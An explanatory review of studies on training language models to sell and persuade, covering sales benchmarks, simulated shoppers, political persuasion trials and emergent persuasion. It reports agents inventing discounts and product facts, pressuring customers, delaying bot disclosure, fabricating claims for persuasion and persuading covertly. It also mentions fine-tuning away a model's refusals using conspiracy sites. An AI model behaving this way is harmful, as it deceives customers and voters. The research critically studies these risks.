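*Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SalesLLM, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and the result is scored from 0 to 10. Half the score is the customer's intention to buy at the end, and half is another model's judgement of how far the agent advanced the deal. The second benchmark, τ-bench, gives an agent a store's written policy and software tools, and tests whether it can complete customers' requests within the rules.

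| Model | SalesLLM score | τ-bench retail tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before tuning | 5.73 | 65% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.51 | 70% |
| Full training without limit examples | 7.13 | 58% |
| Javo | 7.01 | 73% |
| Best frontier model tested | 6.21 | 73% |

The preference stage seems to have made the model better at selling and worse at following a store's rules. The version trained without limit examples scored 0.62 higher on SalesLLM than the supervised version, but its τ-bench completion rate was 12 percentage points lower, below the untuned model's. Adding the limit examples raised that rate to 73% and lowered the SalesLLM score by 0.12, which is within the margin of error. This interpretation assumes that the supervised version was also trained without limit examples, which the training description doesn't make clear.

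The limit examples probably made the agent more likely to follow store policy, with little downside. It is less clear whether they also made it more honest, because an agent can fail a τ-bench task without saying anything false, for example by changing the wrong order. No auditor checked the claims made by the version without limits, and no real customer talked to it.

The live trial doesn't settle the question either. Before any reply reached a customer, a software filter checked its prices, discounts and policy statements against the site's data. Javo and GPT-5.2 had the same filter, so the filter by itself can't explain why one made fewer unsupported claims than the other. It probably lowered both rates, and Tannenbaum gives no figures for what the models wrote before filtering. A shop that ran Javo without the filter should expect a rate of unsupported claims above 0.15%. The filter's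 listed checks also don't cover a product's qualities, so a claim such as "natural latex" could get through.

Even with the same filter and basic instructions, the two agents had different base models, and only Javo had sales training and the limit examples. GPT-5.2 also had those additional sales instructions, which could have made it less careful. In a pilot for the follow-up, Tannenbaum gave a small OpenAI model five invented shopping scenarios, once with instructions to be a helpful assistant and once with instructions to be a sales representative. The model offered something it had no means of doing, such as shipping a cable, in two of five replies as an assistant and four of five as a sales representative. Five scenarios are far too few to establish a rate, but the result is a reason not to attribute the whole gap between 0.15% and 0.56% to the limit examples.

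The missing test would run Javo on live sites with and without the limit examples, keep the filter the same, and audit both versions, ideally before and after filtering.

### Discounts nobody authorised

Models can invent concessions even without sales training. Su and colleagues tested agents that had only prompts and product information, and instructed them to avoid fabrication. Some still offered discounts that were not in their scripts. Su and colleagues mention this as a limitation of the benchmark but do not report how often it happened.

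Su and colleagues do print an example of a related habit. A customer wants shoes for marathon training, and an agent running on a DeepSeek model answers, "We have your size in stock," though the customer has not given a size in the published excerpt. They call such inventions "beneficial hallucinations," meaning plausible details that help close the deal. The agent also offers a trial pair, and the customer decides to order. The conversation scores 8.5 out of 10, compared with 4.2 for a more passive agent in the same scenario.

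The benchmark's judge is instructed to count over-promising against the agent, but most of the score depends on how the customer responds, and customers can respond very well to untrue statements. The version of Javo without limits may therefore have gained part of its extra 0.12 by promising things that the finished product had learned not to promise.

Pressuring customers raised the agent's score less reliably than making things up did. In one scenario, a simulated customer had said she would think about buying a fitness tracker. The agent offered a limited-time discount, then mentioned other hesitant customers who ended up happy, then warned that stock was low. The customer told it to stop messaging her, and the score fell from 4.74 to 3.80. Su and colleagues had trained this simulated customer on human sales dialogues. They suggest that GPT-4o, which they also used as a customer, would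 have tolerated the pressure politely. A company that trains its agent against an overly polite simulated customer could therefore teach it to be pushy.

Telemarketing is harder because the seller starts the conversation. In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to make sales calls, such as one urging a restaurant owner to spend more on advertising. Their reinforcement learning rewards replies that resemble a reference reply from an existing sales dialogue, and reasoning that makes the reference reply more probable, but it does not reward sales. During a call, software also picks a suitable script from a library of successful ones and adds it to the prompt.

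GPT-4 then rated the replies from 1 to 10. Factual correctness improved from 6.44 to 7.87 when the agent analysed the customer's business. When it handled objections, factual correctness rose only from 3.92 to 4.65, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning had already reached 4.64. Overall skill at handling objections rose more, from 4.77 to 6.00. The small gain in accuracy matters because objections are often about price, and an invented discount would be most useful to a seller when answering them.

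Thirty sales professionals played customers in a blind test and voted on persuasiveness and professionalism. They preferred the finished agent to the untuned model in 88.5% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues did not report a trial with real customers, so it isn't known whether the agent sells more or how often it misleads them.

### Telling customers that the seller is a machine

Javo's examples of limits include admitting to being an AI, and older evidence suggests why a model trained only on sales might learn to avoid the subject. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human. They were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that did not identify themselves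 sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

The chatbots made the same highly structured calls whether or not customers knew they were talking to a machine, so the drop came from what customers believed about them. Those who knew were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before.

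That was 2019, and far more people have used AI since. Both agents in the Javo trial introduced themselves as AI shopping assistants in the greeting, and Javo still matched the human staff. Javo's customers had also come to the site and chosen to type, whereas the earlier customers had answered a phone call. No visitor got a version of Javo that hid that it was an AI, so the trial can't show whether disclosure reduced sales, or by how much.

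Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing later in the conversation that the caller is a bot reduced the damage to sales, and they describe this as a way for companies to soften the effect. Delaying disclosure lets the customer hear the pitch while believing that a person is making it. A company that trained a model on such calls, with purchases as the only reward, would be teaching it to delay disclosing that it is a bot.

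Javo's greeting rules out that delay, but a visitor who misses or doubts the greeting may still ask, "are you a real person?" The auditors checked whether each agent answered such questions clearly, but Tannenbaum does not report how often either agent failed.

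## The Stanford simulation of competing sellers

AISO Boost's auditors never checked the honesty of a Javo trained only to sell. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University came closer to that test, though only in simulation. They trained two small open-weights models to win over simulated shoppers, then compared how often the models misrepresented products before and after training. They conclude that competing for an audience makes models less honest, but their sales results support only the weaker conclusion that this training probably made misrepresentation slightly more common.

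Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the Stanford paper's title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, where Moloch, a god said to demand child sacrifice, represents competition that leaves its participants worse off.

### Film characters as customers

El and Zou used two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion weights. They took 1,024 electronics products from a collection of Amazon listings. For each product, a model read the description and wrote two one-paragraph pitches, writing out some reasoning before each. Its instructions were to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description." Each of twenty simulated shoppers then read both pitches, commented on them and chose one to buy.

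GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played all 20 shoppers, each based on a short biography of a film character. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who loves her dog and wants to get back to her aunt and uncle. El and Zou repeated the experiment with shoppers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

El and Zou simulated only the first step of the race to the bottom they warn of. In training, two drafts by the same model competed for one round, and no seller saw a rival's pitch and tried to outdo it.

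### Two ways to learn from the shoppers

El and Zou's first method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the pitch that most shoppers chose and discards the other. An 11-to-9 win counts as much as a unanimous one. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right]$$

where $a$ is the product description, $m_y$ is the winning pitch together with the reasoning before it, and $\pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that text. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with votes choosing the examples, much as Larkfield keeps only the chats that ended in a sale.

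The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the shoppers wrote about the two pitches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the comment from shopper $i$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two pitches, and $\lambda$, which El and Zou set to 1, sets the weight of the comments. A comment can show which part of the winning pitch appealed to the shopper, not just which pitch won. But each product now supplies one pitch and 20 comments, all written by GPT-4o mini, so the seller is trained heavily on predicting GPT-4o mini's prose. El and Zou acknowledge that the simulated shoppers may simply prefer text in their own style.

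Both methods used LoRA adapters of rank 16. Each adapter took one or two hours to train on a single GPU, so almost any deployer could afford to train one.

### Sales and misrepresentation

El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 other products. Each trained model competed against its untuned version, and the table gives its share of purchases in percentage points above an even split. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged three times whether each pitch misrepresented the product, and the misrepresentation rates are averages of those runs.

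| Model | Sales gain, film characters | Misrepresentation | Sales gain, demographic profiles | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | – | 2.28% | – | 2.44% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.26 | 2.41% | +8.82 | 2.70% |
| Llama, text feedback | +5.93 | 2.60% | +7.09 | 3.58% |
| Qwen, untuned | – | 0.91% | – | 1.17% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +0.08 | 1.43% | +3.99 | 1.27% |
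| Qwen, text feedback | +0.52 | 1.27% | +7.75 | 1.24% |

With the film characters, Qwen became less honest without selling noticeably more. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a January 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, restates Qwen's better result as a win rate of 50.5% against 49.5%.

The untuned model had the lowest misrepresentation rate of the three versions in all four comparisons, which covered both models and both audiences. If training made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of that would be about 1 in 81, so training probably raised the rate. The average increase was small, about four extra flagged pitches per 1,024 across the eight trained models. The only large increase was for Llama with text feedback and the demographic profiles, from 25 flagged pitches to about 37.

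### The headline figures

In their abstract, El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and they kept those figures for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The two figures come from versions of Llama trained with different methods. After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's sales rose by 6.3% and its misrepresentation rate by 5.7%. After text feedback, its sales rose by 5.9 points and its misrepresentation rate by 14.0%.

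The two percentages also use different scales. The sales figure is in percentage points above an even split, while the deception figure is a relative change. On a relative scale, rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's share of purchases by 12.5% and its misrepresentation by 5.7%. Text feedback raised them by 11.9% and 14.0%. For Llama's sales pitches, the difference in scale accounts for most of the gap between the modest gains and the disproportionate increases in deception that El and Zou describe. Total sales could not rise, because each shopper had to buy one of the two products.

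The 14.0% increase is from about 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 27. When the rates for each run are converted to counts, GPT-4o flagged 18, 26 and 26 pitches by the untuned Llama, and 28, 26 and 26 by the trained one. The result is fragile because the whole increase comes from one run, and the other two gave the same number for both models. The standard deviation of the untuned model's rate, 0.45 percentage points, is also larger than the increase, 0.32 points.

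That spread covers only repeated judging, not how much the result would change if El and Zou trained the model again or had it write new pitches. Qwen's two baselines hint that this variation could be large. Before any tuning on either audience, Qwen's rate was 0.91% in one set of results and 1.17% in the other, a difference of about 29%, which is twice the size of the headline effect. A commenter on Language Log complained of "spurious precision" in the abstract's decimal places, and the complaint seems fair.

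### A silicone watch case

El and Zou print three pitches for a case that fits a Garmin watch. The untuned model didn't mention the case's material. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning wrote "high-quality materials," and the one trained with text feedback wrote "soft and flexible silicone material." The product description never mentions silicone. The case may be silicone, but the model had no basis for the claim, just as Larkfield's assistant had none for "natural latex."

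Sparse product listings probably make this more likely. One description that El and Zou reproduce, for a refurbished Samsung smartwatch, covers only how Amazon inspects returned goods. A model that has to write an enticing paragraph about the watch has few facts to use beyond the features in the product's title.

The judge may also have missed many such invented claims, because El and Zou didn't ask it to compare each claim with the listing. They asked it, in wording based on American consumer-protection law, whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimised conduct that would probably count as unfair competition or a deceptive practice. A judge that took the question literally could answer no for the watch case, since the pitch recommends only buying the watch. The true rate of unsupported claims could therefore be well above the 1% to 4% in the table.

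El and Zou checked the judge, GPT-4o, by labelling 20 sales examples by hand. Their labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 18, and they list the other two as misrepresentations that it missed. Twenty examples are enough to show that GPT-4o's labels are better than chance, but too few to show whether it misses more false claims from one model than from another. Uneven misses could easily produce a difference of three or four pitches in the main results.

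### Did the false claims sell?

The flagged pitches can explain only a small part of the extra sales, although the paper's title implies that the models traded honesty for sales. If all 27 flagged pitches by the text-feedback Llama had won every vote instead of half, they would have added 1.3 points to its share of purchases, but its actual gain was 5.9 points. Most of the gain must have come from pitches that the judge considered acceptable. Those may have been livelier, closer to GPT-4o mini's own style, or exaggerated in ways the judge didn't catch.

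The comparison between training methods doesn't suggest that lying increased sales either. For each model and audience, the trained version that sold more had the lower misrepresentation rate. These differences are mostly tiny, so they are weak evidence that honesty increases sales.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) found something similar among AI agents bidding against one another for work. Before the agents began to learn from repeated rounds, they fabricated claims by default. Explicit permission to deceive made them fabricate more, but they didn't win more often. Learning from repeated rounds then amplified their deception.

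El and Zou also tested whether the trained Llama's pitches appealed to people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the untuned model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. El and Zou calculate a p-value of 0.00016 by treating every choice as independent. This overstates the strength of the evidence, because many of the choices came from the same person or concerned the same two pitches.

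This is still the best evidence that the training produced more appealing copy, and it partly answers the objection that the shoppers were film characters played by a model. It provides very little evidence about honesty, which El and Zou didn't measure in this test. At a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been flagged. Participants chose between two paragraphs, with no money at stake and no product to inspect.

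### Elections and social media

El and Zou ran the same experiment with campaign statements and social media posts, though they could not train GPT-4o mini on the election task because OpenAI's service rejected the job. Their headline election result combines figures from two models. The 4.9% gain in votes came from Llama, and the 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populist language came from Qwen.

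The largest figure in the abstract is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%. A post counted as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source article, such as 80 deaths in a bombing when the article reported at least 78. With the demographic audience, the trained Qwen had the same rate, 4.79%, but the untuned model's rate was 2.70%, so the rise was 77.4%.

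Llama's posts, by contrast, contained less disinformation after training on the film characters' preferences. The rate fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback, and the posts became more popular. El and Zou say that populism and misrepresentation rose fairly consistently across the two audiences, while the other effects depended on how they described the audience. With the demographic profiles, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

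### What simulated customers leave out

The simulated shoppers saw the pitches but not the listings, so they couldn't detect false claims, such as the one about silicone, or penalise sellers for them. A real customer could read the specifications, look at reviews or return the case. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented facts and so reduce the problem.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a simulation with such a penalty. It uses 793,678 real products and withholds some facts about each one from the seller, which can leave the gap, fill it correctly or make something up. Several versions then penalise the seller's reputation, in one case based on accumulated complaints. This is closer to a marketplace where sellers trade repeatedly.

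The shoppers also could not decide to buy nothing, because their instructions said they would purchase one of the two products. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated users with real purchases, and its title also describes these shoppers. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) makes a related point about advertising, where clicks are rare and even an interested person may not notice the ad. A model trained on forced choices learns to beat another pitch, which may not help much with a customer who would otherwise buy nothing.

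Some researchers are more optimistic about simulated customers. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) argues that models can match how people rate their own intention to buy. El and Zou's human test, which also measured intentions, is consistent with this. Neither study shows that simulated shoppers spend money as people do. Su and colleagues also suggested that a simulated customer can respond too politely to pressure that would drive a person away.

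El and Zou also point out that AI assistants may soon do more of people's shopping. Sellers would then be writing for a model, which would make the simulated buyers in their setup realistic, but only if the assistant relies on the seller's pitch. An assistant that looks up the specifications could catch the silicone claim more reliably than a hurried person.

### Later experiments

The closest follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), trained models with reinforcement learning to change a listener's beliefs. Rewarding only the outcome substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because the reward favoured whatever changed beliefs most, regardless of the method. Some of the fabrication was deception and some was hallucination, where a model produces a false statement without any sign that it has the correct information. The silicone claim could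 be either, since El and Zou didn't test what information the model had.

Training in simulated sales does not always have a clear effect on deception. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents, including fine-tuned ones. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning with an adapter changed the deception rate by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Fifty steps is a short run, so a longer one might have had a larger effect.

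Evidence that commercial pressure itself causes dishonesty is also thin. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether simulated sellers misbehaved more when their revenue was falling. The estimated odds of misbehavior for those sellers were 0.85 times the odds for other sellers, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 2.45. That interval is too wide to rule out a large increase or a large decrease.

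The follow-up papers are more encouraging about remedies. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, supervised fine-tuning for honesty made the model lie less often. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* combined explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took account of how the model persuaded. Together these could make even small models both better behaved and more persuasive. Deployers may therefore be able to sell more without an increase in false claims.

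## Political persuasion experiments: training a model to change minds

El and Zou showed their trained seller's pitches to only 38 people. Other researchers have tested persuasion training on many thousands of people, though with political opinions instead of products. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political positions. They collected 76,977 sets of responses from 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once.

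Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement, in points on that scale, between these participants and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

### Picking the best of twelve replies

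Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion training on the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict from the dialogue so far how much a person's opinion would move. At every turn the persuading model drafted 12 replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the reply with the highest predicted effect.

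Meta's reward model changed how AdLlama writes. This reward model chooses among replies the persuading model could have written anyway, without changing that model's weights, so a deployer could use it even with a closed model.

The benefit depends on how good the reward model is and how much the drafts differ. Suppose the true effects of possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with those effects. On average, the chosen reply then beats a random one by

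$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20, so the extra eight drafts raise the gain by only 15%. More varied drafts or a better reward model would help more.

With the Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3, an increase of 32%. Supervised fine-tuning added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. In the paper's July 2025 preprint, the small Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The abstract's claim that training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%" seems to refer to this model, not the average. The reward model added only 0.63 points for commercial models, possibly because their drafts were more alike.

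| What changed | Persuasive effect, points | Accurate claims, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model choosing replies (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (Llama) | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Ten times more computing in the original training | +1.59 | Higher when later training was the same |
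| Personal information about the participant | +0.43 | – |

Prompting the model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that campaigners favour, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about participants made little difference, even when it included their party, education and reasons for their opinion.

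OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o produced the largest gain in the table. An update to the base model by the provider could therefore make Larkfield's assistant more persuasive and less accurate.

### A smaller study with a different result

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that supervised fine-tuning increased persuasion and that preference optimisation added no significant gain. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and state their position before and after each text.

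They started with an 8-billion-weight Llama model that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so Dalmiere and colleagues first fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, which made it comply. Next came supervised fine-tuning on arguments from a persuasion dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Finally they used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of direct preference optimisation, on pairs of arguments for the same claim, where one had moved a reader's rating further than the other. For each pair, IPO minimises

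$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $y_w$ is the more persuasive argument, $y_l$ is the less persuasive one, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. Training pushes the gap between the two arguments toward a fixed target. If $\tau$ is 0.5, the target is 1, which makes the ratio of $y_w$'s probability to $y_l$'s about 2.7 times what it was before.

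| Text that participants read | Participants | Average change in position |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same, plus supervised persuasion training | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same, plus IPO | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Supervised training added 0.076, or 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006), while IPO added 0.007. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval of about −0.05 to +0.06 for IPO's contribution, so IPO could have added up to about three-quarters as much as supervised training. Dalmiere and colleagues warn that their result does not show that IPO has no effect.

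The two studies measured supervised fine-tuning against very different baselines. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with a Llama that they had already trained for general conversation and prompted to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues compared theirs with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy blogs, and they didn't test a version without that training. Some of their gain may have come from teaching the model to write a coherent argument again.

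Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on tens of thousands of conversations, and at each turn it could choose a reply to what a particular person had just said. Dalmiere and colleagues, by contrast, reused the data from their supervised stage for IPO, and the resulting model made one attempt to persuade per topic, in a fixed text. They picked their training settings by having another model classify the output as coherent or gibberish, so they never tuned IPO for persuasiveness.

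The GPT-4 result makes the smaller study harder to trust. GPT-4 had a persuasive prompt and each reader's profile, yet its texts moved people no more than neutral ones. In the *Science* experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points without conversation, so the written format can't easily explain GPT-4's failure to persuade. In a supplementary analysis, Dalmiere and colleagues also estimate that GPT-4's texts were more persuasive than neutral ones at low, middling and high levels of initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the almost identical averages.

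The larger study is better evidence about what persuasion training can add to a competent chat model. Neither study tested reinforcement learning, which Meta and Baidu use for ads.

### False claims, or just more claims?

Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages (r = 0.84).

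They also examined the combined effect of the most effective model, prompt and training. The conversations they predicted would be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation.

Most of the evidence suggests that the reward model favours replies with more claims, which bring more errors, rather than favouring falsehoods because they persuade. The reward model raised the Llama models' output by 1.15 claims per conversation. The prompt for facts had a similar effect without any training. With it, the newer GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%.

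Hackenburg and colleagues also told the large Llama to use fabricated information, and it persuaded people no better than when it was given the ordinary prompt for facts. This was a mild test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also did not predict extra persuasion across the experiments once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

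Still, if every claim had the same chance of being wrong, adding claims would not change the percentage that were wrong. The most persuasive conversations had about 6.8 inaccurate claims, compared with about 3.6 expected among 22.5 claims at the average error rate. A model that has to keep producing evidence probably uses the well-established facts first and then starts to get facts wrong or make them up.

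Participants were randomly assigned to the reward model, so using it caused the 2.2-point fall in accuracy, even if it did so through extra claims. But persuasion training doesn't always reduce accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by almost five points but barely changed persuasiveness.

People are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

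Reinforcement learning may do more damage than choosing among drafts, because it can make a model write things it rarely wrote before. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, small Qwen models played prosecutors in historical London trials and were allowed to use only the listed evidence. After 100 training steps with a reward for changing the juror's belief, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six when the juror was sceptical. The 8-billion-parameter model also more than doubled its fabrications when asked to persuade a buyer to view a house, a task it had not been trained on.

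In these trials, false information was associated with larger changes in belief, even after the researchers controlled for the strength of each case. This supports the first explanation, but the jurors were models, and human jurors might have reacted differently. Also, the fabrication figures are counts rather than shares of all claims, so longer arguments could explain part of the increase.

### Donations and petitions

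Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether a model could get people to donate money. Participants chatted by text with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

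Claude had no special persuasion training, only a prompt to explain concretely what a donation achieves. It also benefited from the text format. In the same team's experiments on opinions, AI models wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models' advantage disappeared.

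The technique that best changes opinions may not be the best at getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Prompting the model to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Prompting it to help people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and a prompt that combined all the strategies added 23.7.

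Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). With only 15 data points, the true correlation could still be 0.5. The second experiment, with eight strategies, also found no significant correlation. The conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the cause, but they got signatures mainly from people who did.

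### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in these experiments were paid and had agreed to talk with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a less artificial situation. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks, and secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

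After eight weeks, those users' opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical vote for payments of $1,500 a month, the first effect corresponds to 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the second to 21 percentage points.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in about 3.4% of conversations. Although the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy, 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. Even among people who received the covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

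Users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, so they can't say whether persuasion training would have made the brief mentions more effective.

### From voters to shoppers

The result most likely to carry over to selling is that a model can persuade by making many claims, and that people rarely notice the false ones. The problem may be worse in selling, because a model trained to give 20 reasons for buying a mattress would soon run out of facts on Larkfield's product sheet and might invent the rest. But Larkfield can check the reasons against that sheet, while political arguments have no equivalent reference.

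The effect sizes don't carry over to sales. A gain of 2.32 points in agreement can't be translated into a change in the conversion rate, since a shopper also has to afford the product, need it and prefer it to a rival's. Giving away part of a £1 windfall is closer to a purchase, but still very different from spending £600 of one's own money. The petition results suggest that a reward model trained on changed opinions could even train a sales model in the wrong skill. A shopper who opens a chat is often half-convinced already, so proposing a next step, as Javo tends to do, may suit that person better than another paragraph of evidence.

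Political persuasion also fades. In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the models' average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of 10 months. When the team gave the donation participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated. Fading matters less in sales, where the effect needs to last only until checkout or the end of the return period.

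Velez and colleagues' chatbot failed because it had few openings to persuade people. This is less of a problem for a shop because its visitors come to look at products, though most visitors in the Javo trial never typed anything to an agent. Persuasion is easier for a shopping assistant that quietly favours a sponsor, since its user has already asked what to buy.

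## Training on harmless persuasion and its effect on other topics

In the political experiments, researchers told each model to persuade people of an assigned position. A sales assistant, however, also has conversations in which it has nothing to sell. Suppose a customer asks Larkfield's assistant to track a parcel and mentions that she doubts magnesium tablets help people sleep. Larkfield doesn't sell the tablets, and the assistant's prompt doesn't mention them. But an assistant that has learned to overcome customers' doubts might argue with her anyway.

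In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arguments about harmless subjects. The model then argued for conspiracy theories far more often than before, without being asked to persuade. This seems to be the closest published test of whether training on harmless persuasion affects other topics, but the study is small and used no sales data.

### A thousand harmless arguments

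Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7 billion weights, on arguments from an Anthropic persuasion dataset. The dataset has 1,294 arguments on 56 claims, chosen to avoid polarising subjects. They removed all 280 deliberately deceptive arguments to avoid training the model to lie, but report no separate fact check of the remaining 1,014. Each training example presented a claim as the user's message and an argument as the reply. They trained a LoRA adapter of rank 32 for three passes through the examples.

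The test was a modified version of the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, a benchmark with 600 claims in six categories. A simulated user disagrees with a claim, the model replies, and another model judges whether the reply tries to persuade the user of the claim. The original benchmark includes an instruction to persuade, which Chang and colleagues removed.

| Type of claim | Attempts before training | Attempts after training |
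|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |

Attempts also rose for harmless factual claims, which the untrained model already defended 91% of the time.

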